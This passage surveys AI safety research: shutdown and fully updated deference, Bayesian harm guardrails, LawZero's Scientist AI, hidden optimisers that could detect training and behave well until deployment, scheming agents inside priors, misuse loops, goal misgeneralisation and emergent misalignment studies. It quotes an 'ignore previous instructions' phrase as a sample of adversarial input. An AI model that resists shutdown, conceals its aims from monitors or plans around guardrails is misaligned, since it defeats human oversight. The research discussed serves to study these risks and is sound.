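Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has a broader objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference. An uncertain AI accepts shutdown because people know something about its goal that it doesn't. But it could resist shutdown, learn everything they know, and then pursue the goal itself. Once it has finished learning, it has no reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it already has a reason to protect itself.

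Alexander explains the objection with an example in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). An AI thinks that people want the universe filled with blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, when in fact they want none of these. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer tries to switch it off. The AI concludes that blue is wrong but can't tell which of the other two is right, so it expects a guess to be right half the time. If people left to themselves would achieve, say, 70% of what the AI is aiming for, it does better to let them switch it off than to guess. But it would do better still to keep running, find out which of the two they prefer, and achieve 100%.

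Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a co-author of the off-switch game, replied that this AI is certain of something false. Its designers must have given zero prior probability to everything people really want. Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero, so they should use a prior that rules out very little. An AI with such a prior would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. It would also ask whether it may keep observing, since people might object to that too, for example if it is using scarce resources.

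Russell added that the AI's final understanding needn't be perfect. If it pursued a goal that gave people 99.9% of the value they could have had, they would probably still be far better off than without its help. He also rejected the complaint that learning human values only moves the difficulty elsewhere. In his analogy, nobody can guess the square root of a trillion-digit number, but writing a program to calculate it is real progress.

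Yudkowsky answered that an AI will stop exploring before it is certain, once further evidence no longer seems worth collecting. He expects that any learning rule we can now write down would by then have settled on something far from human values. Although a perfect rule would leave no need to switch the AI off, the AI would not let anyone correct a flawed one.

Alexander concludes that the dispute turns on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. That seems right, and accurate prediction doesn't rule out such a model. As in Armstrong and Mindermann's kettle example, very different accounts of what a person wants can predict exactly the same behaviour. Russell's broad prior would avoid excluding the truth, but it wouldn't by itself distinguish between accounts that fit the evidence equally well. Both men also accept that an AI which knew for certain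 what people wanted wouldn't need to ask them.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the critics assume too much. If people urgently ask an AI to stop, their request is evidence that continuing could be catastrophic, so an AI that cares at all about human welfare should want to stop, even if it doesn't share every human value. Thorstad compares such an AI to his dog, which doesn't always do what he wants but won't eat him. He argues that the critics can predict catastrophe only by assuming that an AI would be badly confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them, and that they need to defend this assumption.

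His argument makes it less likely that a roughly well-meaning AI would ignore an emphatic warning, but it doesn't apply to an AI that is indifferent to people. If operators rush to switch off the agent that wants to shut off the town's water, the agent learns only that they have discovered its plan.

The off-switch game starts from the benign goal of serving a person's interests and shows how uncertainty about the details can make an agent cautious. Other designs get an agent to accept shutdown without relying on uncertainty about what people want. *The Oversight Game* (2025) mentions one by Nayebi in which some goals take absolute priority over others. Thorstad describes another by Cullen and colleagues, who train agents to have no preference between a longer and a shorter existence. In their test, agents collect coins on a small grid and can press a button to extend the game. The trained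 agents don't favour longer games, even when a longer game would put many more coins within reach. Thorstad objects that this indifference could mean losing a great deal of useful work.

### Listening to the most cautious theory

Engineers can install a guardrail that blocks an agent's more dangerous proposals, instead of giving the agent a reason to hold back. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) examines how such a guardrail should treat uncertainty about the world.

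In one thought experiment, a committee of wise people holds theories that all fit the available data equally well. One member's theory is correct, but nobody knows whose. Each member estimates the chance that a proposed act will cause harm. Averaging the estimates could understate the danger, because the member who is right might be in the minority. To be sure of not underestimating it, the committee has to adopt the highest estimate. In practice, some theories are more plausible than others, so a guardrail based on this idea also takes account of each theory's posterior probability.

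The mathematics is easiest when the observations are independent draws from the same source. As they accumulate, the posterior probability of the true theory almost surely approaches 1. The proof assumes that the true theory has a prior probability above zero, and that the theories are distinct and can be put in a numbered list.

The guardrail then multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm it predicts, and adopts the prediction of the theory with the highest product. Once the true theory is the most probable, a rival can have a higher product only if it predicts more harm, so from then on the guardrail never underestimates the danger.

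The guardrail may underestimate the danger early on. Suppose the true theory has a posterior of 0.1 and predicts harm with probability 0.4, while a rival has a posterior of 0.5 and predicts harm with probability 0.1. Multiplying each theory's posterior by its harm probability gives 0.04 for the true theory and 0.05 for the rival, so the guardrail adopts the rival's estimate and underestimates the danger by three quarters. The theorem guarantees that such underestimates will eventually stop, but not how soon.

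An agent's observations usually aren't independent, because what it does affects what it sees next. The posterior of the true theory may then never approach 1. But Bengio and colleagues show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it never falls below $\delta$ times its prior. This gives their Proposition 4.3, in which $\tau^*$ is the true theory, $D$ is the data so far, and the maximum is over every theory $i$:

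$$P(\text{harm}\mid\tau^*,D)\ \le\ \max_i\frac{P(i\mid D)\,P(\text{harm}\mid i,D)}{\delta\,P(\tau^*)}$$

The true theory is among those being compared, so the largest product of posterior and predicted harm is at least as large as the true theory's product. Dividing the largest product by the true theory's posterior therefore gives at least the true probability of harm. We don't know that posterior, but it is probably at least $\delta P(\tau^*)$. If it is, dividing by $\delta P(\tau^*)$ instead cannot lower the result.

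With $\delta=0.1$ and a prior of 0.01 on the true theory, the denominator is 0.001. If one theory has a posterior of only 0.001 but predicts harm with probability 0.5, and the rest predict it with probability of about 0.0001, the posterior-weighted average prediction is about 0.0006. The bound is $0.001\times0.5/0.001=0.5$. A guardrail with a 1% limit would allow the act if it used the average and block it if it used the bound.

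The guardrail is so cautious that it would block actions that are very likely safe. With the same figures, a theory that held nearly all the posterior would have to put the risk below about one in 100,000 before the guardrail could allow an action. If that theory put the risk at one in 500, the bound would be about 2, which is useless as a limit because a probability can't exceed 1.

Bengio and colleagues therefore offer a tighter version. They rank the theories from most to least probable and keep each one whose posterior is at least $\alpha$ times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The guardrail uses the highest risk predicted by any theory on this shortlist, so its estimate can't exceed 1. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta P(\tau^*)$, the true theory stays on the shortlist throughout with probability at least $1-\delta$. The theory with a posterior of 0.001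 would still be on the shortlist, and the guardrail would still block the act. But if every theory on the shortlist predicted a risk of at most one in 500, the guardrail would allow it.

*CIVeX* (2026) applies a similar worst-case rule to language-model agents that do jobs like restarting services and migrating databases. The agent may act only if every candidate model of cause and effect implies, with a margin for error, that the act won't do harm. If the true model is among the candidates and the other assumptions hold, the chance that the agent both acts and does harm is at most $\alpha$. But this chance is measured over all proposals, including those the agent rejects. If $\alpha$ is 5% and the agent approves only 4% of proposals, every act it approves could be harmful without violating the bound.

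### An exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has or lacks each of ten features, and a hidden list determines which features pay. An arm's average reward is the number of paying features it has, and random noise makes each payout higher or lower. The agent can see the features but not the list. It starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely, updates by Bayes' rule after each payout, and tends to choose arms it expects to pay well.

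If a payout exceeds a set limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The limit is roughly the average reward expected of the best arm, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. Bengio and colleagues chose this arrangement to imitate cases where a user's profits conflict with safety. Each episode lasted at most 25 steps, and they ran 10,000 episodes for each setting.

The experiment compared four guardrails. The first used the product rule for independent data, though the data weren't independent. The second used the shortlist, and the third used the average prediction of harm. The fourth used the true theory, which wouldn't be available in practice. Each guardrail blocked any arm whose estimated risk was above a chosen limit, and an episode ended early if every arm was blocked.

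The shortlist guardrail's performance depended heavily on $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ was close to 0, the shortlist was long and the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions but little reward. When $\alpha$ was close to 1, it blocked very little and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like the guardrail that used the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The product rule was about as restrictive as a long shortlist.

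The mathematical guarantee holds only at low values of $\alpha$, where the agent earns less. The true list has a prior of 1 in 1,024, so a 90% guarantee requires $\alpha$ to be below about 0.0001, and above about 0.001 there is no guarantee. At the high values of $\alpha$ that let the agent earn more, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of arms with a 50% chance of exploding.

The cheating guardrail prevented nearly all explosions when its risk limit was strict enough, but explosions were common at a limit of 10%, even though it had access to the true risk of every arm. Small risks add up, and an agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

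In this toy problem, the true theory is certain to be among the candidates, and there are few enough candidates for a computer to check every one. It shows that the guardrails behave roughly as predicted, but not how well they would work for an agent acting in the real world. Bengio and colleagues list six open problems, the first of which is how to stop a guardrail from greatly overestimating harm. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent.

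### What the guardrail needs from outside

These guardrails can't determine what to prevent unless someone supplies a definition of harm or data about which outcomes are harmful. Bengio and colleagues propose letting people define harm in ordinary language and having the system consider several interpretations. Under their later Scientist AI proposal, the system would reject an act even if it is dangerous under only some plausible interpretations. In their 2026 safety proof, people still choose which event counts as harmful.

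Data about harm can mislead a guardrail much as the reward signal could mislead the water company's control system. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when sensors record it. The two agree while the sensors work, but if an agent tampers with the sensors, the new data will favour the second theory, which is wrong. A cautious guardrail can keep both theories on its shortlist, which lets it block the first attempt at tampering if the correct theory counts tampering as harm.

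The true theory also needs a prior above zero, and the smaller its prior, the more cautious the guardrail must be to keep its guarantee. The system must then calculate the posteriors, at least approximately. Neth notes that exact Bayesian updating is NP-hard, so it can become impractical as the problem grows. The guardrail must also search for a cautious theory each time the agent proposes an act. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to approximate both steps, but they warn that the agent might then find loopholes in the networks' estimates.

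If engineers meet all these requirements, accuracy makes the guardrail more useful. Evidence that discredits a false alarm takes it off the shortlist, so the agent can do more without taking more risk. But the restraint comes from the rule the guardrail applies to its estimates. In the slot machine experiment, the agent looked for high payouts and the guardrail blocked them, both using the same Bayesian beliefs.

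A saboteur could also use the shortlist to cause harm. The agent that wants the town's water off could act only when every credible theory predicted a high chance of an outage. Its caution would mean it rarely wasted an attempt, and the same theorem would guarantee that it probably wasn't overestimating its chances.

People also have to choose to install a guardrail and keep its limit strict, and they may have reasons not to. In the experiment, loosening the guardrail earned the agent more reward up to a point, after which early explosions lost it more reward than the extra risk gained. An operator who received the reward but didn't bear the losses from explosions would have no reason to stop loosening the limit at that point.

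## Predictors trained to have no goals of their own

A guardrail is only as trustworthy as the system that estimates the harm. If that system had a hidden goal of cutting off the town's water, it could rate the act as safe, and the guardrail would allow it. In February 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a design for an estimator with no goals. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero launched in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues added a theorem about how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor by accident.

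Bengio says some deployed AI agents have pursued goals that nobody specified, and the Scientist AI proposal attributes such goals to two kinds of training. Language models first learn to continue human writing. Human writers want things, tell lies and try to stay alive, so a model that imitates them well may do the same. Developers then reward the answers that human raters like, which trains the models to choose answers for their effect on people. Scientist AI would use neither kind of training. In the 2025 analysis, a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and ways of acting on the world. The design keeps the intelligence, leaves out the goals, and limits the system's actions to stating probabilities.

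### Recording who said what

A system can predict text very accurately and still repeat falsehoods. Suppose that 20% of leaflets about a blood thinner falsely deny that it can cause bleeding. A perfectly calibrated predictor of leaflets gives the false denial a 20% chance, and a system that writes leaflets by sampling from those predictions will include it 20% of the time. Asking for only true statements doesn't solve the problem because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, people who are supposed to tell the truth sometimes lie or make mistakes, and an accurate imitation will too.

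Scientist AI would therefore learn from rewritten data. A process called contextualization sorts every record into two kinds. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven theorems count as facts. Everything else becomes a "communication act", a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, the Flat Earth Society has stated that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards at 9.8 m/s². The dataset would treat it as true that the society said this in 2025, and the predictor would estimate whether the Earth is really accelerating that way.

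The same approach applies to moral claims. People can agree that someone said "torture is wrong" even if they disagree about moral truth. Bengio and colleagues say that even if moral claims have definite truth values, the system isn't guaranteed to converge on them. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* adds that the training "does not thereby produce a saint", because a predictor can forecast whether an act would violate a moral principle without caring about the principle. The proposal therefore doesn't rely on the hope that a good enough reasoner would discover what is good and pursue it.

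### From a question to a guarded answer

The predictor, $Q$, is a neural network that takes a statement $y$ and some context $x$, and returns a probability that the statement is true. It might give a 5% chance of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. Its target is a Bayesian posterior:

$$Q(y\mid x)\approx P_n(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x,D_n)$$

Here $P_0$ is a prior over causal theories that gives shorter theories more weight, and $D_n$ is the contextualized dataset. The training loss measures how far the network's answers are from the posterior, and it is zero only if they match the posterior on every question.

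A second model, the Explainer, helps with questions that the network can't answer well in one step. It proposes possible explanations that nobody has observed, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is. In the hospital, the question might be whether a patient will bleed this week. The Explainer proposes that the patient is sensitive to the drug, and the predictor gives this a probability of 0.3. If it also gives bleeding a probability of 0.6 for a sensitive patient and 0.05 for anyone else, its answer is $0.3\times0.6+0.7\times0.05\approx0.22$.

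When the data contain a claim, the Explainer has to assess whether the claim is true. A drug might be described as safe in a leaflet because it is safe, or because its manufacturer wanted to sell it. The Explainer must weigh these explanations against the rest of the data, and Bengio and colleagues expect this to teach it about drugs as well as leaflets.

Ordinary computer code, called the scaffold, passes questions to the predictor and decides which answers to release. The predictor also serves as the guardrail, estimating how likely it is that releasing an answer would lead to harm. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether a series of steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor gives the steps a 55% chance of working. It also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds it.

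The 2026 rule compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it, using log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. If the chance of harm would have been 1% without the answer, releasing it raises the log-odds by

$$\ln\frac{0.30}{0.70}-\ln\frac{0.01}{0.99}\approx3.7$$

The scaffold withholds an answer if this increase reaches a chosen limit. The estimate averages over theories, unlike the worst-case bound that Bengio and others proved in 2024. The rule assumes that withholding an answer is safer than giving it, which might not be true in an emergency.

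Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a definition of harm that could withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think an imperfect definition is enough for the guardrail, because the predictor isn't optimising to get around it.

A predictor without goals could still help with research. Bengio and colleagues suggest using it to estimate how much an experiment would reduce uncertainty about competing theories. If two theories are equally likely, an experiment is uninformative when both predict the same result and decisive when they always predict opposite results. A guardrail would screen out dangerous experiments, and scientists would decide which of the rest to run.

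### Forecasts that change what they predict

Rewarding a predictor for accuracy can give it a reason to change the world to match its predictions. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who forecasts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game to make his forecast come true. An AI system that only answers questions can also make its predictions come true if people act on its answers.

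Suppose a pessimistic forecast would frighten a bank's depositors. A run on the bank follows 10% of the time if the published chance of one is below 50%, and 99% of the time otherwise. Forecasts of 10% and 99% would both be perfectly calibrated. But the expected Brier penalty is 0.09 for the first and about 0.01 for the second, so a system rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would learn to cause bank runs by predicting them.

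Scientist AI's central training rule, called consequence-invariance, is meant to prevent this. Developers may penalise the predictor for departing from the posterior on a fixed dataset, but they may not reward or select it for anything its answers cause. This excludes learning from users' reactions, and even choosing between two saved versions of the network by which made better forecasts after release. Developers may still add what happened later to a new dataset for a new training run, and the predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers.

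Bengio and colleagues also state the rule mathematically. They relabel possible futures in a way that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, and require training to treat a predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike. In one example, a marker moves left or right along a number line, and any forecast between 25% and 75% comes true because the marker responds to it. Left and right are interchangeable under the prior. If a predictor respects this symmetry and forecasts a 75% chance of a step right from position 3, it must also forecast a 75% chance of a step left from −3. It can't steer the marker to +5 from everywhere, because that would take a push to the right from both 3 and −3. It could still steer the marker to 0 from both sides, so the rule doesn't exclude every kind of steering.

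The training rule removes the incentive to cause a bank run, but someone still has to decide whether to publish 10% or 99%. A published forecast $q$ is consistent if the predictor would still give it after allowing for the effects of publishing it:

$$q=Q\big(y\mid x,\ \mathrm{do}(\tilde Q(y\mid x)=q)\big)$$

The "do" term means that the system publishes $q$. Both bank forecasts satisfy this equation, so the scaffold has to choose between them using a written rule that people can inspect, such as picking the forecast that leads to less harm.

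The 2025 proposal's simpler solution is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer. This can make published forecasts less accurate. Suppose a bridge has an 80% chance of a traffic jam if nobody publishes a forecast or if the published forecast is below 50%, but only a 10% chance if the forecast is higher, because drivers then stay away. The system would answer 80%, but publishing that answer would reduce the actual chance to 10%. A hypothetical question may also contradict the data. The predictor must then condition on something with zero probability, so no answer is uniquely correct. Bengio and colleagues warn that a hidden agent could exploit the freedom to choose among answers.

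The 2026 design avoids much of this loss of accuracy by modelling the effects of publication. But no published forecast for the bridge would be right. The scaffold can publish the closest figure, just under 50%, though the real chance would then be 80%.

### What the theorem proves

Training will stop before the predictor matches the posterior exactly, so developers will always use an imperfect one. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. They prove an upper bound on the chance that training produces such a predictor.

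They sort possible predictors into narrow bands by training loss. A network begins with random weights, and some fraction of the random networks in each band would be dangerous. The largest of these fractions is $R_{\text{shell}}$. Training then makes some networks more likely than others, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a limit on how many times more common it makes the dangerous ones within any band. The result is

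$$\Pr(\text{training yields a dangerous predictor})\le C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}$$

The dangerous fraction of each band starts at no more than $R_{\text{shell}}$, and training multiplies it by at most $C_{\text{bad}}$. After training, the dangerous fraction in every band is therefore at most $C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}}$, and so is any average across bands.

If at most one random network in a million is dangerous in any band, and training makes dangerous networks at most 1,000 times more common, the chance of getting one is at most 0.1%. If training could make them a million times more common, the bound would be 100%, so it would not limit the risk.

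Bengio and colleagues prove the inequality, assuming that some finite $C_{\text{bad}}$ exists. They argue, but don't prove, that both factors are small, and they accept that nobody can calculate either one directly in practice.

Their argument about $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm would require many errors that fit together. In one example, the predictor guards a mental health chatbot, and harming 100 healthy users would take 100 wrongly approved replies to each, or 10,000 errors in total. If 1% of the predictors in a band would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be $0.01^{10{,}000}=10^{-20{,}000}$. They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

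The result depends heavily on the judgements being independent. A single network makes all 10,000 of them, so one misconception, such as treating gradual manipulation as harmless, could make them all wrong. If 1% of the predictors in a band had that misconception, and it was enough to cause the harm, $R_{\text{shell}}$ would be at least 1%.

An appendix instead gives a geometric argument that represents a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with roughly one dimension for each possible question. Suppose there are a million dimensions, and harm requires at least 1% of the arrow's squared length to lie in a particular 100 of them. If every direction is equally likely, the chance of this is below $10^{-7{,}800}$ by the appendix's formula. But real networks may not err equally in every direction, and according to the appendix, the chance can be much higher if harmful errors lie in directions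 where errors are common.

Bengio and colleagues expect $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small because nothing in the training signal favours dangerous predictors, so training could concentrate on them only by accident. But there might be a real chance of such an accident, because training favours networks that can model people who plan and deceive, and a network might need similar abilities to coordinate its own errors. If this made dangerous predictors more common among trained networks than among equally accurate random ones, $C_{\text{bad}}$ could be large.

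Researchers could test these claims by searching for dangerous predictors among those with nearly the same loss. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but a search that found none would not confirm it. Sampling random networks would also reveal little about the low-loss predictors that matter most, because random networks almost never predict as well as trained ones.

### What the theorem leaves out

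Besides honest mistakes and misuse, Bengio and colleagues exclude the safety of agents that people build on top of the predictor, interactions between several predictors, and cases where someone has engineered the prior or the data so that correct inference leads to harm.

The theorem also doesn't cover adversarial queries, which are designed to trick the system, but Bengio and colleagues expect the design to resist some of them. If a document contains the words "ignore previous instructions", contextualization records that somebody wrote those words, and the predictor has not learned to treat them as a command.

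The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm. If the data give no sign that a chemical is poisonous, a predictor that leads people to use it does not count as dangerous, even if the chemical kills many people. More data would help, but more computing power alone would only bring the predictor closer to the same mistaken posterior.

Small risks can also add up, as they did with the slot machine. Suppose the chance of harm starts at one in 10,000, and the guardrail allows 50 answers that each raise the log-odds by 0.1. If these effects add, the odds rise about 148-fold, and the chance of harm reaches about 1.5%. Bengio and colleagues say that developers must check or assume that even the ideal posterior would be safe over a series of answers. If it would be, a simpler argument shows that using the predictor with the guardrail becomes safe in the limit, as more computing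 power brings the predictor closer to the posterior. This argument doesn't need $C_{\text{bad}}$, but it gives no guarantee for a predictor at any particular stage of training.

### Knowledge and aims hidden in the network

A network might work something out and never report it. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge. Training data mostly show what people observed or said, so a predictor asked whether a drug is safe might learn to estimate whether a careful expert would call it safe. The two questions have the same answer wherever experts are right, so most of the data wouldn't distinguish them.

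Bengio and colleagues reply that one fact can explain many records. If the drug is dangerous, that would help explain laboratory measurements, hospital admissions and complaints in several languages, whereas a theory about what experts say would have to account for each separately. The Explainer must also state its reasoning in words, and the probabilities of those statements affect the answer, so an explanation that doesn't support its conclusion would raise the training loss.

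This reply is strongest where measurements are plentiful and weaker where nearly all the evidence is testimony. Bengio and colleagues treat it as an assumption that engineers need to test, for instance by asking the predictor both whether a claim is true and whether someone would make it. They accept that a network could hold knowledge it can't express in words, so their design solves only part of the problem.

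Training might also create an optimiser inside the network, a component that selects answers to serve its own aim. It could answer almost every question well and understate the risk only when that helped its plan. The predictor keeps no memory between questions, which makes long plans harder. But Bengio and colleagues note that the optimiser might work out its situation from the wording of a question, so they recommend leaving out any reference to the AI.

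An experiment on LawZero's research page found that language models can detect some changes to their own workings. Researchers altered the internal activity of models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models processed a sentence, and all of the models could easily identify which sentence was affected. One alteration imitated dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. A model that can detect dropout might be able to tell that it is in training, and a hidden optimiser could use that knowledge to behave well until deployment. The result makes this a reasonable worry, but the experiment tested ordinary language models, not Scientist AI.

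The main reply in the 2026 paper is that a hidden optimiser would need a coordinated pattern of errors, which should be rare. This reply therefore depends on the same unproved claims that $R_{\text{shell}}$ and $C_{\text{bad}}$ are small.

### Theories that contain schemers

A prior broad enough to include the truth will also include some strange theories. Christiano argued in 2016 that some of these could contain strategic agents. His argument concerns priors like AIXI's, which favour short programs. A short program might describe a simple universe in which intelligent beings evolve. Those beings could realise that someone elsewhere uses such a prior to make forecasts, and arrange for their universe to produce correct forecasts. The program would gain weight as its forecasts came true, and the beings could then introduce a false forecast when it would benefit them most.

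Bengio and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that such theories would matter. The first is that hidden goals make a theory longer, and ten extra bits of instructions cut its prior probability by a factor of $2^{10}=1{,}024$. This argument works against a theory that adds an agent to an honest account of the world, but it is weaker against Christiano's example, because a few simple laws can give rise to intelligent beings that the program never has to describe.

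The second reason is more persuasive. Simulating a universe full of schemers takes a lot of computation, and a network with limited computation would have less left for accurate forecasts. The 2026 design also requires every future event to follow a mechanism that already governs some past event. That makes it harder for a theory to predict well for years and then stop, although a mechanism could contain a condition that no past event had triggered.

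Bengio and colleagues add that if the posterior gave significant weight to a malicious agent, it would also predict the agent's harmful acts, and the guardrail would become more cautious. This holds for theories in which the agent acts in the world, but not for theories in which it controls the forecasts, because it could then make a harmful act look safe. The theorem wouldn't help in that case either, because it defines honesty as matching the posterior, and a predictor that matched a corrupted posterior perfectly would have no training loss. The safety argument therefore has to assume a neutral prior, and the 2025 proposal says that this threat needs more research.

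### First products and added goals

The case for Scientist AI is still almost entirely theoretical. The 2026 paper does not report building or testing a system, and it sets requirements for contextualization without giving a finished method. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the core components at scale. Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems.

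The short-term plan in the 2025 proposal is to fine-tune an existing language model into a guardrail. The predictor in the 2026 paper does not start from such a model. If LawZero's first product follows the short-term plan, it could still be useful, but the theorem won't apply to it.

Even a predictor that met every requirement could become part of a harmful agent. Bengio and colleagues describe how a user could repeatedly ask what an agent would do to achieve a goal, take that action, and include the results in the next question. A saboteur trying to cut off the town's water could list 100 possible acts, ask how likely each was to cause an outage, and try the most promising one. All the answers would be honest, and greater accuracy would help him succeed sooner.

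Bengio and colleagues propose using another copy of the predictor as a guardrail that would refuse to answer questions like these. The guardrail would have to be at least as capable as the system it guards. Bengio and colleagues also say that technical measures aren't enough, and call for regulation and international treaties. Greater accuracy would help both the guardrail and the saboteur. To protect the town, developers would need to train the predictor without giving it a stake in the outcome, and keep the saboteur from using it without the guardrail.

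## Experiments that change a system's goal and leave its knowledge in place

The two agents at the town's water main have the same beliefs but opposite goals. An experimenter could try to create a real pair like them by copying an AI system, giving the copy a harmful goal, and checking that both versions still predict the world equally well. If the copy then did harm and the original did not, accurate prediction could not explain why the original was safe.

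Checking that the system's knowledge is unchanged is the hard part of these experiments. In a program made of separate modules, an engineer can replace the goal without changing the predictor. A neural network stores everything in the same weights, so training that changes its goal may also damage its knowledge, and the network might then do harm by mistake rather than because of its new goal. Experiments on neural networks are therefore most useful when they measure knowledge as well as behavior.

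### A drug-discovery program in reverse

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals uses AI to look for new medicines. Its software proposed molecules and penalised any that it predicted would be toxic. When the organisers of an arms control conference in Switzerland asked the company to speak about misuse, its researchers changed the software to reward toxicity instead. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the software generated 40,000 highly toxic molecules within hours. Nobody made any of them. Urbina and colleagues described the exercise in a 2022 paper.

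This is close to the ideal test because the researchers reversed the goal and kept the knowledge. The company had gathered that knowledge to protect patients, but it was just as easy to use for the opposite purpose. A less accurate predictor of toxicity would have produced a less dangerous list.

The molecules existed only as data, so the exercise couldn't show how many of the predictions were right. People also chose the harmful goal, and the software could only make suggestions. The case is therefore strong evidence about misuse, but it provides little evidence about whether a system would acquire a harmful goal that nobody gave it.

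### Skills without the intended goal

Agents trained by reward can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles and is rewarded for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

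Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent's skills carry over to a new setting but the intended goal does not. In training, "reach the coin" and "go right" had earned identical rewards, so the reward favoured neither. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

These agents seem to have been partly mistaken about where reward comes from, but better knowledge might not have changed their behavior. Each agent included a "critic", a component that predicts future reward, and the critic's predictions rose at the end of a level whether or not a coin was visible. But the agents didn't act on those predictions consistently. Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the character could walk through. The critic's predictions were highest just before the wall, yet the agent walked through it and kept going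 right in all 114 cases.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert. They then paired it with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent could observe the negative rewards it was collecting, which were evidence of its error, but it kept following its partner and collected more.

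Further learning did correct another of their agents. This agent earned reward for chopping down trees in a small simulated world where trees grew back faster when more were standing. As it became better at chopping, it cleared nearly everything, and its reward collapsed. After a long barren period, it learned to leave enough trees standing. In a version where a fully cleared forest could never regrow, the agent destroyed the forest before it could learn to do this.

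New observations can sometimes help even without new rewards. A follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), describes an agent that continued to learn in the altered levels without information about reward and generalised correctly to the coin. This is evidence in favour of better-informed systems, but the agent used an algorithm designed for this kind of extrapolation, and the standard agent did not make the same correction.

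In all of these studies, "goal" is a description of behaviour. Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to a system if one can view its behaviour as performing some task well, and they say the system need not represent the goal internally or desire to achieve it. This definition distinguishes an agent that runs skilfully to the wrong place from one that falls into a pit. It is less reliable for predicting what the agent will do next, because several goals can fit the same behaviour. Before the experiment with the permeable wall, "go to the wall" explained the CoinRun agents' behaviour about as well as "go right".

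### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, giving it further training on examples of insecure computer code. Nature Asia's Japanese-language notice of the 2026 journal version reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. Some answers recommended violence, and others said that AI should enslave humanity. A model fine-tuned on secure code did not show this effect.

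Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment. According to Nature Asia, they suggest that training a model to behave badly in one task reinforces that type of behaviour elsewhere, but how it spreads remains unclear.

The 20% figure overstates how often the model misbehaved in general. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that Betley and colleagues picked those eight questions because they had produced interesting answers. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

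In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight openly available models on 13 sets of bad examples to find out whether knowledge survives such training. They tested each model for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and dangerous advice, and left out questions on the subject it had been trained on. They tested ability separately, using science questions, mathematics problems and precise written instructions.

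Their measure of misbehaviour allows for how often a model misbehaved before. If $r$ is the rate before fine-tuning and $r'$ is the rate after, the shift is

$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r}$$

A model that went from 20% to 44% would have a shift of 0.3, because it would have covered three tenths of the distance to misbehaving every time. The average results were:

| Model | Shift towards misbehaviour | Change in ability (points) | Change in coherent answers (points) |
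|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

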